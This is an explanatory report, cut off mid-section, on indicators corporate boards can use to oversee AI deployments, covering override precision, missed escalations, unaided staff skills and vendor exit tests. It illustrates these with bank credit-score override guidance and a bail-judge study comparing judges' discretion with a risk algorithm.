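# Measuring overrides, escalations, staff skills and vendor dependence: indicators for boards that oversee AI

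## What boards see of an AI deployment and what cost and accuracy leave out

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and the large budgets, and asks how the company handles its risks. Management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs the company and decides which software to buy, which staff to train and who checks whose work. Directors meet a few times a year, and most of what they know about daily operations comes from papers that management writes for them.

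When a company uses an AI system for insurance claims, customer questions or loan applications, the figures most likely to reach the board's papers are what the system costs or saves and how often it is right. Both matter, but in many deployments people still accept or change what the system proposes, take the cases it cannot handle, and do the work themselves when it is down. Neither figure measures how well they do this.

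The consultancies that write for directors mostly agree on where the board's job stops. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) says the board oversees whether management makes the right decisions and adapts quickly enough. Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, written for the accounting and consulting firm EY, wants directors more involved in shaping strategy but also says that "boards should not dictate strategy". For indicators, this division means that management measures and fixes problems, while the board asks whether the figures exist, whether anyone independent has checked them, and what management did when they changed. The weakness of this arrangement is that the executives who chose the AI system also choose the numbers by which the board will judge it. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the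 US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), calls this "circular governance" and warns boards against it.

Directors do not rate the information they receive about AI highly. In PwC's 2026 survey, 31% rated information on workforce readiness for AI as good or excellent. The share was 25% for information on AI investments and returns, and only 18% for metrics that link AI outcomes, risks and business performance. PwC released these percentages before the survey itself, gives no number of respondents, and sells advice on the subject, so the figures are best read as a rough sign of widespread dissatisfaction.

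The NACD's 2025 survey of public company boards is better documented and covers what boards had done. Of 211 respondents, more than 62% said their board set aside agenda time for AI. Far fewer reported specific steps: slightly under 25% had written AI oversight into committee charters, 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt the company, 21% had audited where the company uses AI, and just over 11% had approved an annual AI budget. Sampling error could put the 21% off by five or six points, and the survey is a year old. Even so, the gap between the share of boards that discuss AI and the share that have audited its use is too wide for sampling error to explain. A board without a list of the company's AI systems can hardly ask how often staff overrule them.

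The same organisation asked 237 respondents to name the biggest barrier to adopting AI, and 32% named uncertainty about the return on investment. This may partly explain why financial figures displace other measures.

### Overrides, escalations, unaided performance and vendor dependence

A recommendation is an AI system's proposed decision on one case, which a person may accept or change. An override is a person's decision that differs from the recommendation. For example, a firm's expense software marks a taxi receipt as a duplicate and recommends refusing it, but the accounts clerk finds two trips on the same day and pays the claim. Companies keep a person in the process in large part to allow such overrides. How often the clerk overrides the software does not show how often she is right.

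An escalation passes a case from the AI to a person, or from a person to someone with more authority. For example, when a woman writes to a phone company's chatbot to close the account of her father, who has died, the chatbot should hand the conversation to an employee. If it quotes her the early termination fee instead, that is a missed escalation, a case that needed a person but did not reach one. Companies can count escalations from the queue that staff work through, but to find missed escalations, somebody has to check the cases that the AI closed by itself. Escalation precision, the share of escalated cases that needed escalation, doesn't count missed escalations, so a company can score perfectly on it while hundreds of customers get stuck with the chatbot.

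Unaided performance is how well staff do the task with the AI switched off. It matters during outages, when a payroll clerk, for example, has to work out holiday pay by hand. It also matters because staff who can no longer do the task alone may have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI, so the first sign of lost skill could be fewer good overrides.

Vendor dependence is how much a company's work would suffer, and for how long, if an AI supplier withdrew or changed its product. For example, a small letting agency might write all its letters to tenants with one AI product, whose supplier then gives thirty days' notice that it will close the service. The disruption could last an afternoon or several months, depending on things the agency has probably never checked, such as whether it can export its templates. It could find out in advance with an exit test, a rehearsal in which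 a company moves work to another supplier or to its own staff and records the time taken and the loss of quality.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Of the four, overrides have the most developed arithmetic. Three ratios do most of the work:

- Override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations that a person could have changed
- Override precision = overrides that replaced a wrong recommendation with a right decision ÷ all overrides
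- Error catch rate = wrong recommendations that people corrected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 500 are wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. Two teams review the same 10,000 cases, and each overrides 300. Because the answers are yes or no, each override either corrects an error or creates one.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
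| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 60 |
| Errors introduced | 100 | 240 |
| Override precision | 67% | 20% |
| Error catch rate | 40% | 12% |
| Errors remaining | 400 | 680 |

Team A starts with 500 errors, removes 200 and adds 100, which leaves 400. Team B also starts with 500, but it removes 60 and adds 240, which leaves 680. The company would have made fewer errors if it had accepted every recommendation without Team B's review. Yet if the two teams were paid the same, a report of the system's cost, accuracy and override rate would be identical for both.

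Team B has real skill at finding the AI's mistakes. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a team that overrode 300 cases at random would correct about 15 errors, while Team B corrects 60. It still adds more errors than it corrects, because the AI is right so often that even fairly good suspicions are usually mistaken. For yes-or-no decisions, if a team makes N overrides and a share p of them (its precision) are right, it corrects pN errors and introduces (1 − p)N, so the number of errors changes by (1 − 2p)N. Errors therefore fall only when precision is above 50%, however accurate the AI is. With three or more possible answers, this calculation is less exact, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

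Precision and the catch rate can each mislead when read alone. A reviewer who correctly overrides a single recommendation has a precision of 100% but has caught only one of 500 errors. Reversing all 10,000 recommendations would catch every error but create 9,500 new ones. Override quality therefore means both ratios together, reported with the net change in errors.

The override rate depends on which recommendations the company lets staff see. If it sends 8,000 of the 10,000 straight through and shows staff only 2,000, the same 300 overrides amount to 15% of the recommendations that a person could have changed. Management can therefore move the rate from one quarter to the next by changing which cases it routes to staff. The calculation also gives every error the same weight. If Team B's 240 new errors were small refunds paid in error and its 60 corrections were operations wrongly refused,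 a board might reasonably prefer Team B. Finally, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including those in which staff agreed with the AI as well as those in which they did not, because the errors that nobody caught are all among the agreements.

### Who has proposed such indicators

The guides written for boards only partly cover these measures. PwC asks management to decide when a human must "approve, review, override" or stay accountable for an outcome, and notes that many companies want to avoid overdependence on any single model or vendor. But its thirteen illustrative metrics include nothing on overrides, unaided performance or exit tests. They include the percentage of employees who complete AI training on time and the number of significant AI incidents escalated to senior leadership, which covers system failures rather than individual cases that needed a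 person. PwC also warns boards against relying solely on activity metrics such as sessions and users, but one of the thirteen is the share of eligible staff who use approved AI tools daily.

Sandlin and colleagues measure vendor dependence as the percentage of the total AI budget spent with the top three AI vendors. They also list lock-in, with limited ability to switch providers, as a warning sign. Spending is easy to extract from the accounts, which is useful for a quarterly figure, but it is a weak measure of dependence. A company may pay very little to the supplier whose model sorts every incoming claim and a great deal to one whose product it could replace within a week. High concentration is a reason to run an exit test, but measuring it doesn't replace the test.

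On skills, Henderson and Smith propose that boards set indicators for the development, retention and advancement of junior workers. They worry that automation removes the routine tasks on which beginners learn. They interviewed 19 stewardship leaders, who represent large investors in dealings with the boards of companies those investors own. Just over half raised the concern that losing on-the-job learning would drain expertise over the longer term. Nineteen interviews cannot establish that this is happening, but the investors represent $45 trillion in assets, and directors will hear their opinion. Promotion and retention figures also don't measure how well junior employees work without the AI, since they can stay and advance without ever doing the task unaided.

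The three guides raise overlapping concerns but have almost no measures in common. None proposes an override rate or a measure of whether overrides were right, although American bank regulators have written about overrides of credit scores since 1997.

Young (2026) makes a much stronger claim of agreement in *Adoption Telemetry*, which proposes using the logs that AI systems already produce to measure how far a workforce has adopted AI. Young writes that the literature on organisational behaviour "has converged on override rate" and override accuracy as core indicators of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. Young supports this with a single article, by Atanassova, Khan and Khan in *Academy of Management Perspectives* (2026). The same sentence cites a 2024 survey of research on reliance and describes the measurement literature as still working toward consensus.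 "Converged" is too strong a word for this evidence, but researchers have distinguished misuse from disuse of automation for about three decades, and pairing override rate with override accuracy is a natural way to tell the two apart.

Young's proposal is more useful than the claim. He would label each piece of an AI agent's work by its outcome: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated by design, or abandoned midway. With those labels a company could identify a team that overrides good output, or one where every task that is at all difficult ends up with a person. It could also identify rubber-stamping, where work goes out at a high rate while review declines. Young stresses this pattern because it would score best under his existing method, with high completion, few escalations and no overrides. A board that looks at cost and accuracy would probably be pleased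 with it too.

Overrides are hard to identify because a company has to connect what a person did later to what the AI proposed earlier, and Young concedes that this is "a join that production systems frequently do not record". His own data format does not record it either. It logs that someone called on the AI and whether the task succeeded, but not whether a person accepted the result. He specifies the five labels but has not implemented them. The rest of his method has so far run only on simulated staff, with thresholds that he describes as proposals. A director who asks for the company's override rate may therefore first learn that nobody can calculate it until management changes the software.

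Boards also have little to compare their rates with. Young looked for published base rates and found few that fit. In pooled studies, doctors overrode close to 90% of automatic warnings about drug interactions, with a range from 49% to 96%, but dismissing a pop-up is different from reversing a decision. In controlled studies, between 27% and 42% of clinicians, depending on expertise, followed incorrect advice. Sellers of AI customer service report escalation rates from 2% to 26%, which Young treats as marketing claims because the sellers define a resolved case differently from one another. A board whose own rate is 3% cannot tell from these figures whether that is high or low.

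### What the law asks of boards and companies

None of the rules discussed here requires a board to look at an override rate, but several make it hard for a board to manage without that or a similar measure.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight case by case. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for informing them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for failed oversight only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. That is hard for a plaintiff to prove. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a suit proceed against directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak because, on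 the facts alleged, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, even though the business depended on safe food. None of these cases involved AI, but by analogy, a lender or insurer whose main decisions now start with an AI recommendation would want its board to get regular reports on how those decisions go wrong.

Delaware also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent. In an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, a law firm argues that this protection presupposes human expertise and accountability, so a board must rely on the people who validate an AI system's output and not on the output itself. If that is right, it matters how well those people catch errors. The article treats oversight as part of the duty of care, but *Stone v. Ritter* placed it under the duty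 of loyalty. That is more serious for directors, because a Delaware company may exempt them from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about overrides, although it addresses companies and not boards. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and in judging creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs under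 its control for at least six months. The Act doesn't test how well people use their power to override, so both Team A and Team B could satisfy Article 14.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for free-standing uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. *The National Law Review* reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

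Singapore has gone furthest in addressing boards directly, though only in the financial industry. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk, which cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The expectations in Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027, and institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet those in Sections 5 and 6, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 requirements as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as covering capability and controls over an AI system's life cycle. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use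 of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that boards and senior management must regularly review the institution's AI policies and risks and set up clear internal reporting of incidents.

The guidelines state what the supervisor expects but do not have the force of a statute. In *From principles to practice*, the law firm Hogan Lovells described the recommendations in MAS's November 2025 draft as non-binding but thought it increasingly likely that MAS would examine AI governance in routine inspections. The draft recommended that institutions give the people who oversee AI the capabilities and authority to do so. It also recommended that human oversight allow for automation bias and decision fatigue and include documented interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. A bank that documents each intervention alongside the AI's original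 recommendation has the record that Young found missing from so many production systems.

Under the final text, institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If an institution cannot bring the risk of such a service within its own limits, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank that has never rehearsed replacing a service does not know whether it can.

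## Overrides of credit scores in American banks, 1997 to 2026

Long before most companies used anything they called AI, loan officers were overriding recommendations based on credit scores, which rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. In the 1990s, American bank regulators began to write down how to count these overrides.

*Credit Card Lending* (1996), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, explains how lenders build a credit score. A developer sorts past accounts into good and bad. Many banks count an account as bad once it is 90 days overdue. The developer then uses statistical analysis to find the facts in applications and credit reports that best separate the two groups, such as length of employment or debts relative to income. Each fact carries points, and an applicant's points add up to the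 score. The bank's managers choose a cut-off, and the bank normally approves applicants above it and refuses those below. Raising the cut-off reduces both the number of loans and the number of defaults.

A credit score cut-off separates applicants only by their probability of repaying. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an OCC bulletin to the chief executives of national banks, gives an example in which a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for each bad one, and the odds improve as scores rise. Some people above any cut-off will therefore default, and many below it would have repaid. A loan officer who knows something the score leaves out may be able to tell which.

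### The two kinds of override

A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A high-side override refuses an applicant who scored above it. The OCC recommended a separate rate for each:

- Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off
- High-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a small loan and the cut-off score is 210. Officers refuse 240 of the 8,000 applicants who score above it, a high-side override rate of 3%, and approve 300 of the 2,000 who score below it, a low-side rate of 15%. The bank's overall override rate would be 5.4% (540 of 10,000), and a director who saw only that figure could not tell how often the bank lends to applicants below the cut-off.

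The low-side rate also depends on how the bank treats borderline cases. Most banks in 1996 had a person review every application within a set number of points of the cut-off. Some defined a band, for example from 190 to 210, and left everyone inside it out of the override figures. If 600 of the 2,000 low scorers fall in that band, including 240 of the 300 who were approved, the bank can report 60 overrides out of 1,400 applicants, or about 4% instead of 15%, without changing any lending decisions. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to measure from the top of the band.

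### Reasons, loan officers and defaults

A bank has its loan officers record a reason for each override, usually as a short code. The OCC grouped the reasons into three types. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override rests on a fact that the score doesn't include, such as large deposits at the same bank. An intuitive override rests on what the OCC called "gut feeling". The recorded code may not give the real reason, because an officer who simply likes an applicant can usually find a fact to cite, so somebody has to compare a sample of codes with the loan files.

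Banks can also sort overrides by who made them. A December 1997 BankersOnline article, *OCC Issues Guidance On Credit Scoring*, advised lenders to track overrides by department and loan officer and to look for officers who do not trust the score. It added that if those officers do know better, the score doesn't work. The bank has to wait and see which borrowers repay to find out whether the officers are right.

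According to the OCC, a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan, and a small bank may need another 6 to 12 months to make enough loans for a valid analysis. A quarterly report on how overrides performed therefore describes decisions made about two years earlier, perhaps by officers who have since left.

Suppose that 24 of the 300 low-side loans in the example default (8%), as do 194 of the 7,760 loans above the cut-off (2.5%). The low-side loans are then about 4% of the bank's loans but 11% of its defaults. People with low scores are expected to default more often, so a fair test of the loan officers compares these borrowers' defaults with what the score predicted for people like them. If the score predicted 36 defaults among these 300 loans and only 24 occurred, the officers chose well. The newsletter Compliance Action (1999) therefore went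 too far when it called a disproportionate number of such loans among those gone bad "concrete evidence" that the system worked and the loan officer didn't.

The low-side overrides may still have lost money. If a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $1,900, the 276 good loans earn $27,600 and the 24 bad ones cost $45,600. When a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, low-side overrides are profitable only if the share of borrowers who repay is above L ÷ (L + G), which here is 95%. These officers were right 92% of the time. Precision of 50% would be enough if all errors counted equally, but here one default wipes out the profit from 19 good loans. The bank's board would need to see the officers' 92% compared with both thresholds, because the comparison with 50% suggests that they have useful judgement and the comparison with 95% suggests that they should override the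 score less often.

### What the regulators asked for

In 1996 the OCC worried mainly that officers would override scores so often that the scores became pointless, and warned that "a large number of overrides is equivalent to having no cutoff at all". Its bulletin of 20 May 1997 followed several months in which examiners found excessive overrides, badly trained staff and computer systems that could not track how scores performed. In the bulletin, the OCC told management to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides". In an appendix, it asked each bank to set its own maximum override rates, report all overrides by reason and phase out any it could not show to be effective. The OCC accepted that override rates might rise temporarily while a bank moved from human judgement to an automated system. It also wanted banks to watch the rates for signs that a score did not capture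 something important about borrowers.

That last concern became the main one in joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC (2011), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The guidance covered models of every kind, and the agencies assumed that experts would sometimes ignore, alter or reverse the output of almost any of them. They told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the results. They considered a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

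Overrides that consistently improve on the score are a much better sign that the model needs rebuilding than a high override rate is. Officers who regularly beat the score probably know something that a developer could add to it. A high rate with poor results may only mean that the officers are overconfident, which rebuilding the model won't fix. Override results can also get worse after a successful rebuild. Once the developer has added what the officers knew, the easy corrections disappear, and the remaining overrides are likely to be the doubtful ones. A board that saw precision fall after a rebuild could wrongly conclude that its staff had become careless.

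Regulators withdrew both texts on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew SR 11-7. In its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC rescinded its copy of the 2011 guidance, along with the 1997 bulletin and its appendix.

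The new guidance never uses the word "override". Its nearest passages concern "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output, and records that help a bank track exceptions. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists override analysis among the detailed discussions that the agencies dropped. This does not necessarily mean that the agencies think overrides are unimportant. They also cut much else, after complaints that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than they had intended. Banks can still analyse overrides as part of the general monitoring described in the new guidance, although it no longer specifically suggests doing so.

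The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they kept, in a footnote, their power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers traditional statistical models and other AI. A bank that uses a language model to recommend loan decisions must therefore rely on its general risk controls. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

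### The rumoured 10% limit

In December 1999 a reader asked the newsletter Compliance Action about a rumored guideline that examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10% of its scores. The newsletter replied that "the word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, did use this figure, but that it was not in their written procedures. It named no examiner or document, so the origin of the number is unclear. Some examiners may well have used it informally.

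The OCC's written guidance on overrides from 1996, 1997 and 2011 contains no such limit. In 1996 the OCC told examiners to compare a bank's override rates with those listed as reasonable in the score's manual, whether a vendor or the bank wrote it. In 1997 it let each bank set its own maximum and explained that the right level depends on the product, how far the bank has moved towards automation, and whether the score determines the decision or only informs an officer.

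The example bank's override rate is 3%, 4%, 5.4% or 15%, depending on which applicants it counts, so it could pass or fail a 10% test without changing how it lends. A fixed limit would also restrict loan officers most when the score is failing and their judgment is most useful. In the OCC's illustration, a change in the market cuts the odds at a score of 200 from 60 good accounts per bad one to 30, which roughly doubles the share of bad loans at that score. Officers who noticed this early would refuse more applicants above the cut-off and might reach the limit, although the bank would do better to raise the cut-off for everyone.

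A threshold makes more sense as a reason to look more closely. Compliance Action suggested an audit at an override rate of 5% or even lower, to find out which branches and officers the overrides came from.

### Overrides and unequal treatment

The rumour linked overrides to discrimination for good reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. When a bank lends strictly by score, applicants with the same score get the same answer, though the score itself may still be unfair. When officers can make exceptions, the answer may depend on whom they feel comfortable with. BankersOnline gave the hypothetical example of an officer who overrides a refusal for a 37-year-old white man he feels he knows, and asked whether the officer would do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

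The override rate can hide such a pattern. The 15% low-side rate in the example could combine a rate of 20% for 1,000 white applicants with a rate of 10% for 1,000 Hispanic applicants with similar scores. The gap would not prove discrimination, since the white applicants might have had more savings at the bank, but the bank would need to explain it.

The 1997 appendix set out how examiners would test the explanation. They might compare people outside the protected group whom the bank had approved by override with protected applicants it had refused at similar scores, to check whether those refused were as well qualified. They could also compare protected applicants whom the bank had refused despite a passing score with others it had approved at about the same score. In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who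 signed the bulletin, said that a bank could use overrides to expand one kind of lending, provided it did so "on a fair and equal basis".

*Fair Lending*, another OCC handbook for examiners, still lists unclear rules for overrides, undocumented reasons and relatively high override percentages as signs of possible discrimination, though it gives no number for what counts as high. The handbook was not among the texts that the OCC rescinded in April 2026, so a bank that stopped tracking overrides after the new guidance could still have to account for them in a fair-lending examination.

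### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

All the evidence on defaults so far comes from people who received loans. For the example bank, the full record looks like this:

| Score and decision | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off, approved | 7,760 | 7,566 | 194 |
| Above the cut-off, refused (high-side override) | 240 | unknown | unknown |
| Below the cut-off, approved (low-side override) | 300 | 276 | 24 |
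| Below the cut-off, refused | 1,700 | unknown | unknown |

The bank can check its low-side overrides because it made those loans, but not its 240 high-side overrides, where it refused the applicants. If all 240 applicants would have defaulted, the officers were right in 516 of their 540 overrides, a precision of 96%. If all 240 would have repaid, the officers were right in 276, or 51%. The error catch rate is even less certain, between 13% and 73%, because it also depends on the 1,700 other refusals.

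Neither extreme is likely, but the bank cannot tell from its own records where the truth lies between them. If the 240 were no riskier than the people above the cut-off whom the bank approved, about 6 would have defaulted, and the officers turned away 234 good customers to avoid those 6. The OCC's 1997 instruction to phase out overrides without proven benefit was therefore much easier to apply to approvals than to refusals. Officers also have a reason to prefer refusals, because they will hear about the approvals that default but probably never about the good customers they refused.

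The gap also affects the score. The OCC noted that developers include rejected applicants in their data by estimating how they would have performed, and it counted this among the limits of such models. Low-side loans supply some real outcomes from below the cut-off, but only for people an officer considered promising, so they are a poor guide to the other 1,700. To find out how those people would perform, a bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults. Bail decisions leave a similar gap, because a defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date, and economists have developed a partial statistical solution.

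## Bail judges who depart from a risk score

After police in the United States arrest someone, a bail judge decides whether that person goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The judge often has a computed risk score and a recommendation, and can override the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) estimated that 90% of the judges in one city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Their 2023 working paper reports the same shares and supplies the detailed figures.

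### The court and its risk score

The court serves a large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues do not name. Its judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping down pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new offence. By law, they may consider nothing else at this stage.

The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain, and a lower score leads to a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins. Judges get the scores in a report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges or signs of mental illness. They generally decide from this report before the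 hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, from October 2016 to March 2020:

| Recommendation | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 (harsh overrides) |
| Detain | 3,142 (lenient overrides) | 2,721 |

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, but the rate was 12% for recommendations to release and 54% for recommendations to detain.

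The study counts a case as detention if the defendant stayed in jail, whatever the judge intended. Judges can set monetary bail, and the defendant typically has to pay 10% of it as a deposit before going home. Some of the 3,784 harsh overrides may therefore involve defendants whom the judge expected to pay. A company that measures overrides similarly has to choose whether to count what the reviewer decides or what happens to the customer, since the two can differ.

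### How the comparison works

A strict judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They rank defendants by score and work out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the lowest-scoring defendants, up to the share that the judge released:

- Effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the defendants she released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

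Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or get arrested. If she had released the same share but chosen the defendants with the lowest risk scores, the estimated rate would be 13.8%, so her discretion adds 3.2 percentage points to the rate. If she had followed the algorithm's ranking but released more people than it recommended, the effect would be zero, because she would differ from it only in leniency. The result is closer to a net change in errors than to override precision, since it doesn't show which of her overrides were right.

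The difficult part is the 13.8%. Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail and, like refused loan applicants, left no outcome to measure. To fill this gap, the authors use differences between judges:

1. They take all defendants below a given score, for example everyone the algorithm recommended for release.
2. For each judge, they calculate what share of this group the judge released and how often those released committed misconduct.
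3. They plot the judges as points, draw a straight line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how often the whole group would have committed misconduct if everyone had gone home.
4. They repeat this for other scores, which gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at every release rate the judges chose.

This works only if the judges receive similar defendants. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on the time of arrest. Within the same kinds of shift, the paper finds no systematic differences between defendants assigned to different judges. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because judges are not assigned by lot, but the effect is much the same.

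Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

### If the assumptions fail

If one judge regularly got riskier defendants in ways the records don't show, she would look less skilled than she is. The straight line could also be wrong. If judges all detain the same few very dangerous people, nobody observes what those people would do if released, and the line will make the algorithm look better than it is. This is less of a worry at low scores, where at least one judge usually released everybody. Extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assuming the worst about the remaining defendants, still leaves 87% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Across this and several other calculations, the share stayed between 87% and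 98%.

The paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, but this estimate is less secure. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and the estimate falls to 41% without the adjustment for shifts and rises to 92% with a curved line instead of a straight one.

This result is very sensitive to the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean the judges jailed the safer people. But if the estimate for all defendants were just one percentage point higher, the figure for the detained would be about 15%, and the judges' choices would look much like random ones. A board can reasonably trust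 the finding that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm, but can put much less trust in the finding that most did worse than chance.

### An average of 2.4 points

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. Judges counted as better if they had more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm, which is a generous test. These judges handled about a fifth of the cases, and their discretion lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, while the other judges' discretion raised it by 3.5.

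A board that saw only the average might reasonably end all overrides, which would cut misconduct by about 2.4 points. Ending them only for the weaker group would cut it by about 2.8 points, because the better judges' overrides reduce misconduct. The true difference between the two policies is probably smaller, since the authors sorted judges by their estimated results, and some of the better group will have been lucky.

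The override rate would not have helped the board tell better judges from weaker ones. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict performance either. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists a background in law enforcement as a difference between the groups. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the judges' other characteristics.

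The differences between judges seem to last. For 54 judges, the authors used the first half of each judge's cases to predict performance in the second half, and the correlation was 0.64 after correcting for noise. But they warn that the estimates are generally too imprecise to judge individuals. A company in the same position would know that some of its reviewers add value without being sure which ones.

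### What the better judges did

To find out where the skill came from, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. In fact, the better judges did better than their predicted decisions and the weaker judges did worse, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

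Some of this information is in the reports. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, although having one does little to predict misconduct, and they gave too little weight to warning signs that predict it. In a survey of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls the evidence suggestive because the study included only 62 judges, and only 28 of them answered the survey.

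Weaker judges were also influenced by unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Better judges' rates hardly changed, though the difference between the groups was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all judges, misconduct did not detectably fall when releases did.

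The better judges may instead have achieved their results by changing what defendants did. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while weaker judges relied more on monetary bail. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge could get better results than the algorithm without making better predictions. Adding missing facts to the risk score would not reproduce that benefit, because the court would need treatment programmes to be available when judges require them.

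Judges also follow recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm agreed with them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises most studies in this field for treating a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait. In a company, a fall in the override rate after a public scandal could likewise mean that reviewers have become more afraid, even though the AI has not improved.

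### Judges with other aims

Judges may care about things the score doesn't measure. A judge might release a single mother and detain a man with no dependants whose risk is slightly lower. The study would count this as poor prediction, even if the judge had predicted both risks perfectly.

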